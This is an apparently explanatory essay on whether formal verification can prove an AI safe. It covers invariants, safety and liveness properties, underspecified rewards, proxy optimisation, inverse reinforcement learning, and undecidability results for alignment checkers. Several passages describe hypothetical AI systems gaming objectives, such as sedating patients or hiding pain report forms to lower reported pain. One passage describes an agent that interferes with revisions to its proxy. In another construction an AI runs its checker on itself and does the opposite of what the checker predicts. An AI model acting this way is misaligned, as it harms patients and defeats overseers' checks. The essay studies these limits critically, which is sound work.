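# Specifying and verifying an AI's values: what can and cannot be proved about a complex adaptive system

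## What a proof of safety is, and what it needs

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Companies including Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon use it on components where a fault would be serious (Wing, 2020, *Trustworthy AI*). A newcomer to AI safety may ask whether the same method could prove that an AI will behave well, as computer scientists prove that a sorting program sorts.

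A sorting program is easier to prove correct than an AI that advises patients or negotiates on somebody's behalf. Sorting has an exact definition: the output contains the same items as the input, each as often as before, in ascending order. Very little outside the program affects whether it succeeds. For the AI, "behaving well" has no agreed definition, and the outcome depends on what the patients and the other negotiators do.

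### The form of the claim

A verification claim has three parts: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E, which holds the assumptions about the world, the users and any other agents; and a specification, P. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes these as the three inputs to a verifier, the tool that does the checking. The claim is that S, placed in E, satisfies P, written E, S ⊨ P. The verifier returns yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system in which P fails. In Wing's example of a self-driving car, S is the car, E is the traffic, roads and pedestrians, and P might be safety or robustness. The sentence "this AI is safe" specifies only S, so nobody can prove or refute it until someone adds E and P.

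A lift shows all three at a size that fits on a page. Its controller must never let the lift move with the doors open. In the model S, the motor is on or off, the door is open or shut, and a bolt that holds the door is in or out, which makes eight possible states. The lift begins with the motor off, the door shut and the bolt out. It changes state only by these steps:

| Step | Condition | Effect |
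|---|---|---|
| Bolt the door | door shut | bolt in |
| Start | bolt in | motor on |
| Stop | none | motor off |
| Unbolt the door | motor off | bolt out |
| Open the door | bolt out | door open |
| Shut the door | none | door shut |

The environment model E allows passengers to press any buttons in any order, so any step whose condition holds may come next. It also assumes that nothing except these steps moves the door, the bolt or the motor, which rules out someone forcing the door open with a crowbar. The specification P is that the motor is never on while the door is open.

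The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it always holds. P is too weak to be the invariant. It holds when the motor is off, the door is open and the bolt is in, yet the next step from that state could be "start", which would move the lift with its door open. The lift never reaches that state, but P alone does not exclude it. A stronger condition, Inv, does: *if the motor is on, the bolt is in; and if the bolt is in, the door is shut*. *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance* (Lamport, 2018) gives three conditions for a proof of this kind, and Inv meets them.

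1. Inv holds at the start. The motor is off and the bolt is out, so neither "if" applies.
2. Every step preserves Inv. The bolt goes in only when the door is shut. The motor starts only when the bolt is in. The bolt comes out only when the motor is off, and the door opens only when the bolt is out. Stopping the motor or shutting the door cannot break either half.
3. Inv implies P. If the motor is on then the bolt is in, and if the bolt is in then the door is shut.

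So P holds after any number of steps and any sequence of button presses. The checking was easy, but according to Lamport, finding the right invariant is the hard part, even for people who have done it many times.

P is a safety property in a technical sense that Alpern and Schneider (1985) made precise in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as the set of executions that have it. A property is a safety property if every execution σ outside it has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can fix. That is, for some i, the first i states of σ followed by any continuation β are still outside the property. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls that stretch a bad prefix. One recording of the lift moving with its door open refutes P, whatever happens afterwards. "Every passenger eventually arrives" is a liveness property, because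 no finite recording refutes it; the passenger may still arrive. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Correct sorting, for instance, combines "never stops with a wrong answer" (safety) and "stops" (liveness).

"Safety" in the technical sense therefore covers less than it does in everyday use. A lift that never moves satisfies P, and so does one that falls down the shaft with its doors shut and its motor off.

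### What a verifier can get wrong, and what no verifier can do

A sound verifier never certifies a system that violates the specification, and a complete verifier certifies every system that satisfies it. Either property is trivial to get alone, because a program that always answers "no" is sound and one that always answers "yes" is complete. When lives are at stake, soundness comes first, because an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous system, while an incomplete one only rejects some good systems.

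Some limits on proof come from the question itself, whatever tool is used. A yes-or-no question about a whole class of cases is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The classic example is Alan Turing's question of whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. It is still possible to prove that many individual programs stop. A question is intractable if an algorithm exists but the time or memory it needs grows too fast with the size of the system to be practical. The lift has only eight states, but a controller with 300 two-valued parts has 2³⁰⁰, roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to list. The invariant argument doesn't require listing the states, so engineers can use it to verify some systems with enormous numbers of them, but only if somebody finds the invariant.

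### Proof and testing

Testing means running the system on chosen cases. A single failure shows that the system violates its specification, but a pass shows only that the system meets it in the case tested. Wing points out that testing every case is impossible when the state space is large or infinite.

Sorting itself supplies a good example of the difference. TimSort is the default sorting algorithm in Java, Android and Python, and de Gouw and de Boer put the number of computers, phones and cloud services that use it well into the billions. They and their colleagues set out to prove the Java version correct and could not, because it was wrong. As de Gouw, Rot and colleagues (2015) report in *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken*, the attempt turned up a bug that crashes the program. They worked out the conditions that trigger it, wrote a corrected version and proved mechanically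 that this version does not contain the bug. (That is a narrower result than a proof that it sorts.)

Testing can find errors quickly. Lamport wanted to check whether every step preserved proposed invariants. For one small model, of an algorithm by which three processes take turns, a complete check would have had to begin from about 1.6 × 10¹³ states, so he tried random samples of states instead. On a simplified version of Paxos, a method by which several computers agree on a value, every random run found a planted error within seconds, whereas ordinary exhaustive checking takes about two and three-quarter days on 16 processor cores. The method also found faults in three invariants that he had believed in for years. But he also writes that "failure to find an error proves nothing."

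A long run of good behaviour is weak evidence that software is safe, because a small change in conditions can have a large effect on what it does. Physical machines mostly respond to small changes in small ways, so a driver who has taken a car round the block can guess how it will manage a hill. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

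### A proof is about a model

The lift proof concerns three two-valued variables, but a real lift is a heavy object whose bolt can shear. The philosopher James Fetzer used this point to attack the whole field of program verification. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, Fetzer (1988) argued that the phrase "program verification" relies on an ambiguity. "Program" can mean an algorithm, which is a logical structure and therefore suited to deductive proof, or it can mean something running on a machine, which is a causal thing whose behaviour people can learn about only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing the performance of programs was not even a theoretical possibility.

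In a letter of protest to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues (1989) said Fetzer was attacking a straw man, because the field had never claimed an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied by distinguishing absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to causal systems, from the inconclusive, relative verification that does. He had some grounds for thinking that people in the field held the view he attacked. Tony Hoare, one of its founders, had written in 1969 that pure deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it. McCarthy (1989), a founder of AI research, wrote in a draft reply, *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, that the field's goal was to eliminate the testing of programs on cases.

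The best reply to Fetzer accepts his premise but denies that much follows from it. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, held that verification is applied mathematics, which proves theorems about a model and applies them to the world so far as the model fits. Nobody can prove the fit, but people can gather evidence for it. Barwise calls confusing a model with the thing it models the Fallacy of Identification, and he thought both sides of the dispute had committed it. Astronomers who predict an orbit also rely on a model whose fit they can't prove, and no one concludes that celestial mechanics is pointless. If anything, computers are a favourable case, because people built them and know how they work.

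Current practice supports Fetzer's claim that a proof never removes the need for empirical checks. The team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel whose functions are all verified, still tests it. A team member gave Paulson a list of what they test: code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations outside the proof, speed and timing, how well the kernel works with other software, and whether the interface is the one people wanted. Paulson also mentions researchers who found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, a verified compiler. But if Fetzer meant that a proof leaves the engineer no better off, he was wrong.

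The more important point for AI comes near the end of Barwise's essay, where he says that proving a program computes its algorithm doesn't show that the algorithm suits the place where people will use it. He observed that many bugs arise because nobody foresaw some situation or use, rather than from programming errors. To rule those out, E must include the users, with their beliefs, wishes and abilities. He thought modelling the computer, or even the solar system, was "a piece of cake" compared with that. In a letter that the column printed in February 1990, a reader pointed out that Barwise had quoted Hoare's famous sentence without the words "in any given environment", which correspond to E.

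McCarthy made the same distinction using the example of a program that clears aircraft to land. Whether the program issues the right instructions for the inputs it receives is a purely mathematical question, but whether the aircraft land safely also depends on working sensors, obedient pilots and the absence of aircraft outside the system. The second question becomes mathematical only if there is a mathematical theory of how pilots behave.

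An AI in general use is at the far end of this scale. It works inside a complex adaptive system, such as a market or city traffic, whose many interacting parts change their behaviour in response to one another and to their surroundings. Seshia and colleagues write that it may be impossible even to list the variables that E should contain for a self-driving car in rush hour. The standard remedy is to let E include more behaviour than could really occur, as the lift's E does with its buttons, but in traffic this produces so many false alarms that the result is useless. If the system keeps learning, S is no longer fixed either.

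### Five meanings of "impossible to prove"

People who say that nobody can prove an AI safe may mean any of five things. The five have different causes and remedies, and none implies that the AI is unsafe.

1. No adequate specification exists. The claim lacks its P. Wing warns that some of the properties people want, ethics and transparency among them, have yet to be formalised and may never be. A proof of some other property, however rigorous, does not fill the gap.

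2. No algorithm decides the question for all systems. This is undecidability, and Rice's theorem extends it to almost every question about what programs do. It is a statement about a class and never about one system. For a single fixed system some algorithm does give the right answer, if only the one that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no"; the trouble is knowing which.

3. This one system is safe, but a given theory cannot prove it. Suppose that the lift controller also searches, for ever, through all the proofs that follow from the axioms of standard set theory, and starts the motor with the door open if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the lift is safe. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the same axioms, if consistent, cannot prove that they are, so they cannot prove the lift safe either. Someone who accepts their consistency as a further axiom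 can prove it at once. The example is contrived, but it shows that "unprovable" always means unprovable from particular assumptions.

4. The check costs too much. A neural network whose training has ended, with inputs of limited size, is a finite object, so an exhaustive check exists in principle. In practice nobody may be able to afford it. Better algorithms, smaller systems or weaker specifications can move this limit, whereas no advance in computing makes an undecidable question decidable.

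5. The environment model is wrong or unavailable. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) concedes that a faithful and sufficiently precise model of the environment "may be difficult or even impossible" to provide. If E is missing, nobody can state the claim. If E is wrong, the proof may be flawless and still not apply, as with the lift once somebody brings a crowbar. With an AI the corresponding surprise could be quite ordinary: its users find out how it responds, and start to behave differently.

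## Writing values down as a formal specification

Proving that S, placed in E, satisfies P doesn't show that P was the right property to specify. Whoever wrote the lift's specification presumably also wanted passengers to arrive, but P doesn't require that. Checking the proof wouldn't reveal the omission, because the proof is correct.

Proof alone can't show that P is right. The engineer could prove that P implies a second formal statement, Q, but someone would then have to compare Q with what people meant. At some point a person must read a formula and judge whether it matches what they had in mind, and that judgement isn't part of any proof.

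For an AI, even deciding what P should match is hard. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, borrows five candidates from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A system can move closer to one while moving away from another. Großmann also warns that people easily reconstruct intentions after the event. If nobody fixed the intention beforehand, they can call almost any bad outcome "unintended", and no test could show that the system did what they intended. A written specification at least sets the standard in advance.

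### When an objective guarantees a property

Designers often give an AI an objective R, a rule that scores what happens, rather than a property P. They then train or program the AI to score highly. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation, and Opt(R) is the set of policies with the highest score under R. R guarantees P only if every policy in Opt(R) has P. A single optimal policy without P is a countermodel, because it satisfies the premise (the policy is optimal) but not the conclusion (the policy has P). R is an underspecified objective if Opt(R) contains policies that differ in ways people care about.

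A robot starts in the bottom left square of a two-by-two floor and has to reach the top right, moving one square at a time and never diagonally. A vase stands in the bottom right square and breaks if the robot enters that square. The reward function R gives 10 points for arriving and subtracts 1 point for each step. The property P is that the vase never breaks.

| Route | Steps | Score | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
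| Up, then right | 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 | intact |
| Right, then up | 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 | broken |

No route is shorter than these two, so both are optimal and R does not guarantee P. A policy that chooses between them by coin toss is also optimal, and it breaks the vase half the time.

A particular robot may still be safe. If its program tries "up" before "right" whenever two moves tie, its owner can prove P. But the proof depends on the tie-breaking rule, which belongs to S, and another robot with the same R may have a different rule. Theorists need such rules too. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) numbers all the possible distributions of outcomes and has its agent choose the lowest-numbered of the best ones.

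A small penalty for breaking the vase, such as 0.1 points, fixes the example. The second route now scores 7.9, so every optimal policy goes up first, and R guarantees P. A penalty this small is enough only because the two routes tied. Suppose the robot starts at the bottom left of a floor with two rows and three columns, with its goal at the bottom right and the vase between them. Going straight through takes two steps and scores 8 before any penalty, while going round takes four steps and scores 6. With a penalty of 1 point, breaking the vase still scores higher, 7 points to 6. This objective is worse than underspecified, since every optimal policy violates P. The penalty has to be more than 2 points, so someone must decide how many extra steps the robot should take to avoid breaking a vase.

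The condition on Opt(R) also applies only to a robot that optimises R perfectly. A trained system may fall short of the optimum, and then P depends on how. Entropic objectives, which reward an agent for keeping many or diverse futures reachable, must meet the same condition.

### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

The designer could go on adding penalties for the carpet, the cat and so on. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, uses information theory to argue that no such list can be complete. Let O be the true classification of states as harmful or harmless. Its entropy, H(O), measures in bits how uncertain someone is about whether a state is harmful before learning anything. If half the states are harmful and all are equally likely, H(O) is 1 bit. The conditional entropy, H(O | Spec), is the uncertainty left for someone who has the specification. The mutual information, I(O; Spec),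 is the difference between the two. Young's theorem is that I(O; Spec) is always less than H(O), or equivalently that H(O | Spec) is always above zero.

Young gives a short proof sketch, which comes apart into four steps.

1. The true classification is external to the specification.
2. So it contains information that the specification lacks.
3. A complete specification would determine the classification fully, which means H(O | Spec) = 0.
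4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so no specification is complete.

Step 3 is standard information theory, and step 4 follows. If "external" means that something other than the specification settles what is harmful, step 1 is reasonable, but step 2 doesn't follow from it. Suppose a hospital committee considers four drug combinations, A, B, C and D, and decides that giving A or B is harmful. A programmer copies the ruling into a specification. If the four are equally likely, H(O) is 1 bit and H(O | Spec) is zero, so the specification is complete even though the ruling came from outside it.

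Suppose instead that "external" means the classification contains information that the specification lacks. Then step 2 follows, because it repeats step 1, and the conclusion has gone in as a premise. On either reading the proof fails. (As stated, the theorem is also false wherever nothing is harmful. H(O) is then zero, and mutual information cannot be less than that.)

Young adds three conjectures about "semantic entropy", the spread of meanings that people attach to a word such as "harm". The first is that no formal system can guarantee alignment with the truth if that spread is above zero. Young argues that a specification cannot capture all of the true classification because that classification has positive entropy. This does not follow, since a tossed coin has one bit of entropy and a photograph of the landed coin captures the whole bit.

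Young proposes to measure H(O) by how much people disagree when they label cases, such as 1,000 medical triage scenarios. But Young defines O as giving one answer for each case. If people disagree because some cases have no single right answer, O doesn't exist as defined, which would be a more serious problem for anyone writing a specification than the one in the theorem.

Young's examples are better than the proof. Chemotherapy may be harmful in one context and beneficial in another, people may discover an algorithm's bias years after its release, and designers may have to add categories, such as emotional harm, to rules that lacked them. These are good reasons to expect gaps in any specification of harm written today. But the claim they support is an empirical one about harm, and it may well be false of a narrower concept.

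An argument that avoided the circle would compare the information that a safe objective needs with the information that designers can supply. Marklund and colleagues attempt this. They ask how many bits about the designers' true preferences an objective must carry if a very capable agent that maximises it is to achieve at least some safe level of value, V. Their lower bound is

bits ≥ (1/a) × D(V ‖ v), where D(V ‖ v) = V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v)).

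The quantity v is close to the value that results from maximising an objective unrelated to the designers' preferences. Its exact value is the mean for the best such objective plus half a standard deviation. The quantity a is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent can bring about the easiest outcome. D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/a appears because most outcomes are out of reach, so the designers have to supply about 1/a alternatives.

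Whether this bound is prohibitive depends on the numbers. With V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and a = one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is too little to deter a designer. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure by treating an outcome as a long record of everything the agent observes. They suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that designers might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

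The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about another that is almost identical. A second version groups outcomes into clusters of equal value and assumes independence only between clusters, though according to the paper even this is unlikely ever to hold exactly. Human values are surely more regular, since somebody who minds a broken vase will probably mind a broken jug. So nobody yet knows whether the bound is large for real human values, but a critic can see which of the theorem's assumptions to dispute, which Young's proof does not allow.

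### Learning values from behaviour

If people can't write R down, a machine might be able to infer it by watching them, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine R.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two hidden things: a reward function R, which scores actions by what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy and contains all the person's skill, errors and biases. They assume the observer has full knowledge of the environment and of the policy π = p(R), which is what the person would do in every situation. Even so, for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π. The planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives proves this.

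A woman who always walks round a vase may want it whole and plan well, may want it broken and be perfectly bad at getting what she wants, or may not care and walk round it from habit. All three explanations will always predict the same steps, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. Asking her won't either, at least in this model, because her answers are behaviour too.

The mistake could have serious consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about the regret of a policy, meaning how far it falls short of the best policy for a given reward function. For any policy the machine adopts, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible, and the person's behaviour alone cannot rule out that this is their real reward function.

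The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help the machine reject the second account of the woman, though most people would call that account absurd and expect simplicity to rule it out. The complexity of an explanation is measured here by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A program can turn an account of the woman into its opposite just by reversing the sign of her reward function and having the planner reverse it back, so the two accounts are about equally complex. Accounts like the one from habit are among the simplest, since they contain little beyond the policy itself.

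A realistic account has to include the exact strength of every bias. Armstrong and Mindermann mention anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers change what people will pay, and ask why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their claim that realistic accounts are more complex is weaker than the one-line theorem. They offer it as a conjecture with qualitative support, and they have to assume a "reasonable" programming language because program length depends on the language.

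Machines may still be able to learn what people want. People regularly guess each other's wishes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. An engineer can write some of these down. A common choice is that people make mistakes at random but favour better options over worse ones, though psychologists have found many systematic errors that don't fit it. A proof about a machine that learns values would need some such assumption as a premise, and behavioural data alone could not confirm it.

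### Objectives that leave something out

Designers who write an objective down usually include what they can measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to the things they leave out. In its model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and true utility rises with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and resources are limited, so eventually the attributes can't all be raised at once. A robot maximises a proxy, an objective that rises with some of the attributes and omits the others.

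Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the robot could score higher by lowering an omitted attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

Optimising a specification that omits something we value may or may not be a disaster. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, resources allow any state with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can go below 0. The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total utility of 6.64. A robot that maximises x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If the world started at x = y = 3, utility has dropped from 6 to 4.25. If it started at x = y = 2, utility has risen slightly, from 4 to 4.25, even though all the beauty has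 gone.

The second theorem identifies when the loss has no limit. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states at least as good as u is compact (roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to states that are either infeasible or worse than u). Then optimising any such proxy eventually takes utility to any chosen level or below, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The converse also holds. In Neth's example, lowering the floor of y from 0 to −10 lets the robot raise x only from 4.25 to 4.32, and total utility falls to −5.68.

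Neth finds this condition too weak because it doesn't show that real floors are low, and at x = y = 2 the floor was high enough to prevent a net loss. He also finds it too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value, although proxies can fail there as well. He suggests replacing it with Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. When this condition holds, optimising the proxy ends worse than doing nothing. It holds at x = y = 3 and fails at x = y = 2. It is also easier to apply, since a hospital manager, for example, can ask whether any gain in the measured results would make up for patients losing all their privacy. Neither theorem shows how soon the damage comes, since both concern where optimisation ends.

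*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy can still fail when it includes every attribute people value. It considers proxies that rise with each of these attributes but weigh them differently than people do. When the possible states are bounded, there is a proxy of this kind that drives true utility down to some level η or lower exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier has utility η or lower. (The frontier consists of the states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls.) In Neth's example, the corner with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0 is on the frontier. A proxy that gives happiness twenty times the weight of beauty ends in that corner, as does the one that omits beauty.

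Researchers could check the learned objective against true values on a huge sample of states. Cross and colleagues model the world as a bounded, continuous space and show that some catastrophic objective always passes this check, however closely the two must agree and however large the share of the space on which they must do so. This objective matches true values almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at the worst state, which a strong enough optimiser will seek out. Cross and colleagues admit that the objective is not a natural one and that they have shown only that it exists, with no estimate of how likely training is to produce it. Their counterexample rules out a proof that near-perfect agreement guarantees a good outcome, but it is poor evidence about how often things go wrong.

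A more ordinary mistake is to reward a step towards a goal as if it were the goal itself. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the real goal is worth a large reward M, but the designers' objective wrongly gives M/20 to a state that is only a means of reaching it. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state, which lowers its average reward, so under the mistaken objective it does best to stay in the intermediate state forever.

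Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could leave every omitted attribute unchanged, or the designers could keep revising the proxy as the world changes. The first is hard to do when nobody has a list of the omitted attributes, and the second works only if the robot doesn't interfere with the revisions.

### Partial specifications

A person can set a maximum dose without being able to define good medicine. Suppose a drug pump must never deliver more than M milligrams in any 24 hours. Its controller tracks the total, T, delivered in the past 24 hours and delivers a further dose q only if T + q ≤ M.

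The invariant is T ≤ M. It holds at the start, when T is 0. Each delivery preserves it, because the controller first checks that the new dose would not take T above M. Between deliveries, T can only fall as old doses drop out of the 24-hour window. So the limit holds whatever a nurse, a patient or an AI adviser requests, provided the pump delivers what the controller orders and the clock is right. The proof doesn't depend on a theory of human welfare, or on whether the pharmacologist who supplied M chose the right value.

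Young's inequality would not affect this result even if it were true. An incomplete specification misses some harms, but designers can still exclude the harms they can name, and Young advises building systems that operate safely despite the gaps. Großmann, who argues that alignment in general is neither well defined nor solvable, accepts that designers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Several research programmes build on such partial specifications.

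The dose limit leaves out most of what a doctor would care about. A pump satisfies it even if it never delivers anything, contains the wrong drug, or is attached to a patient who refused treatment. A dying patient in severe pain might be better off above the limit. Designers can add a rule for each of these cases. Marklund and colleagues point out that people can typically patch an objective against a failure once they have identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

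The omissions matter more when a system is optimising something else within the limit. Suppose an AI chooses treatments to minimise the pain that patients report, and its designers allow it only policies that respect the dose limit. Every policy it can choose then has P. But the AI could lower reported pain by sedating patients with a different drug or by making the report form harder to find, and the proof about the dose would still be correct.

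## Undecidability: why no general checker for alignment can exist

The drug pump had an exact specification and a short proof, but no single program can take the code of any AI, together with an exact specification P, and always answer correctly whether the AI satisfies P. The argument works equally well when P is "never print the word *attack*", so the vagueness of human values is not the reason.

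### The halting problem

The argument starts from Alan Turing's question about halting. Suppose a program D takes the text of any program and an input for it, and always answers correctly whether that program will eventually halt or run forever on that input. We can then write another program, G, which takes the text of a program and uses D to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text. G loops forever if D answers "halts", and halts if D answers "runs forever".

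When G runs on its own text, it loops if D's answer about this run is "halts", and halts if the answer is "runs for ever". D is wrong either way, so no program can do what D was supposed to do. Turing's result concerns Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory.

### From halting to alignment

Computer scientists usually prove a question undecidable by a reduction, which shows that anyone who could answer it could also solve the halting problem. For alignment, the reduction turns any machine M and input x into an agent A that works as follows.

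1. Simulate the next step of M on x, with no effect outside the agent.
2. Do something harmless, such as answering a user's question politely.
3. If M has just halted, do the forbidden thing. Otherwise go back to step 1.

If M halts on x, A eventually does the forbidden thing; otherwise, A stays harmless forever. So A satisfies P exactly when M does not halt on x.

A can be written mechanically from M and x, so anyone with a perfect alignment checker could solve the halting problem by submitting A's text and reading the result. Since the halting problem is unsolvable, no perfect checker can exist. This holds whether the checker reads the code, runs tests or consults a neural network, and however long it takes. The proof assumes only that an agent can keep acting harmlessly while it computes and that some action violates P.

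*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem in this way to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI would harm people. A blog post, *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023), adapts the argument to a language model that prints one harmless sentence for each step of the machine it simulates, and a sentence advocating violence if the machine halts.

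*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in order and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, is that no such number exists. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so a perfect checker would settle the conjecture.

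A language model on its own is not a Turing machine, since it does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) trace the difficulty to the tools that people connect to the model. Their agent asks a computer to run program p on input x and, if p returns a result, asks it to run a dangerous program q. The agent always chooses its next action promptly, but it runs q exactly when p halts on x, so for a suitable p no algorithm can tell which inputs are dangerous. A time limit on each tool call would defeat this construction but would not be enough in general, because an agent with unlimited rounds and storage could simulate p one step per round.

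### Rice's theorem

In the 1950s Henry Gordon Rice proved a result that covers far more than forbidden actions. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A semantic property depends on what a program does, not on how its code is written, so if two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs, either both have the property or neither does. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

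The proof generalises the reduction. Suppose that the silent program, which never produces any output, lacks property P. Since P is non-trivial, some program q has it. Given M and x, we can write a program that first simulates M on x and then, if the simulation ends, does whatever q would do with its input. If M halts on x, the new program behaves like q and has P. Otherwise, it behaves like the silent program and lacks P. A checker for P would therefore solve the halting problem. If the silent program has P, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

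Alignment is a property of a system's behaviour, whereas "the code is under 100 lines long" is a property of the text, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it and a computer can check it easily. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) applies the theorem to any AI architecture that can compute anything a Turing machine can, and shows that alignment is a non-trivial semantic property of such systems.

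### Confirming violations and confirming safety

If the agent A is unsafe, running it for long enough will show this, because the forbidden act occurs after finitely many steps. A recording of those steps is the bad prefix that refutes a safety property. No finite run can show that A is safe, however, since M might halt at the next step.

No other method of confirming safety works in every case either. Suppose a procedure eventually returned "safe" for every safe program and never for an unsafe one, though it might run forever on the unsafe ones. Running it alongside the program would eventually produce either that verdict or a violation, so the two together would make a perfect checker, which cannot exist. This also rules out any system of finite, machine-checkable certificates that covers every safe program and no unsafe one, because a procedure could try all possible certificates in turn.

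Pérez-Acle compares three requirements on this basis, asking whether some procedure eventually confirms every case and never confirms a wrong one.

| Requirement | Every violation confirmable? | Every case of compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | yes | no |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | no | no |
| Eventually answer every request | no | no |

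The last row is worse than the first because answering requests is a liveness property. Suppose a program receives a single request and answers it if and when M halts on x. The program violates the requirement exactly when M never halts, so a procedure that confirmed every violation would also confirm every case in which a machine runs forever, and no procedure can do that. Suppose another program receives numbered requests and, for request n, simulates M on x for n steps and answers only if M has not halted by then. This program answers every request exactly when M never halts, so no procedure can confirm every case of compliance either.

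The middle row covers leaks. Suppose a program publishes "done" at once if it holds one secret, but only after M halts if it holds the other. The program leaks which secret it holds if and only if M never halts. An observer still waiting for the delayed "done" can't tell whether it will come.

### Does it help if the system must halt?

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem and propose a way around it. A longer version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), was published in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports* with the same proof sketch and remedy. They assume that a judge function, J, already exists, which takes an input and the AI's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They show that no program can decide, for an arbitrary AI,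 whether J would accept its output for every input. To show this, they describe an AI that runs the supposed checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Melo and colleagues stress that the undecidability result is about checking an arbitrary AI. Designers can instead start with a finite set of models and operations already proved aligned, and combine only those. The system should also always halt, meaning that it reaches a final state after finitely many steps. Melo and colleagues claim that once halting is decidable for such systems, other non-trivial properties, including alignment, become decidable too.

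That claim is false as it stands. Halting lets us judge the output on any one input, but there may be infinitely many inputs. Given any M and x, write a program B that takes a whole number n and simulates M on x for n steps. B then prints a forbidden sentence if M has halted and a harmless one if it hasn't, and stops. B provably halts on every input because its loop runs at most n times. We can check any single input, such as 1,000, by running B on it and applying J to the output. But B is aligned on every input exactly when M never halts on x, and no algorithm can decide that for every M and x.

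The claim becomes true if the same limit on the number of steps applies to every input. A program that must stop within T steps can read at most T symbols, so only finitely many inputs make a difference and a checker could in principle try them all. This argument does not apply to B, because B's running time grows with n. The main worked example in both versions is a neural network with inputs of L bits, which gives 2ᴸ cases to try. For a prompt of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, that is about 10²⁴⁰⁸ cases. The global step counter that Melo and colleagues suggest would also make the claim true, if its limit is the same for all inputs.

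Both versions also suggest a penalty for running past the allotted time that is larger than any reward the system could earn. The journal version adds formulas in which the penalty for elapsed time keeps growing. Such a penalty gives an agent that maximises the resulting score a reason to halt, but a trained system that falls short of the maximum might keep running.

Building a system from proved parts doesn't depend on halting. As in the invariant proof for the lift, the starting parts must have the property and every permitted combination must preserve it. Someone has to prove preservation for each way of combining parts, and a combination can fail to preserve the property. Two drug pumps that each stay within a limit of M milligrams a day can together deliver 2M to a patient connected to both. Franco and Gershenson likewise conclude that individually safe agents can be unsafe as a group.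 Melo and colleagues show that stacking a finite number of network layers preserves halting, but halting is much easier to preserve than alignment.

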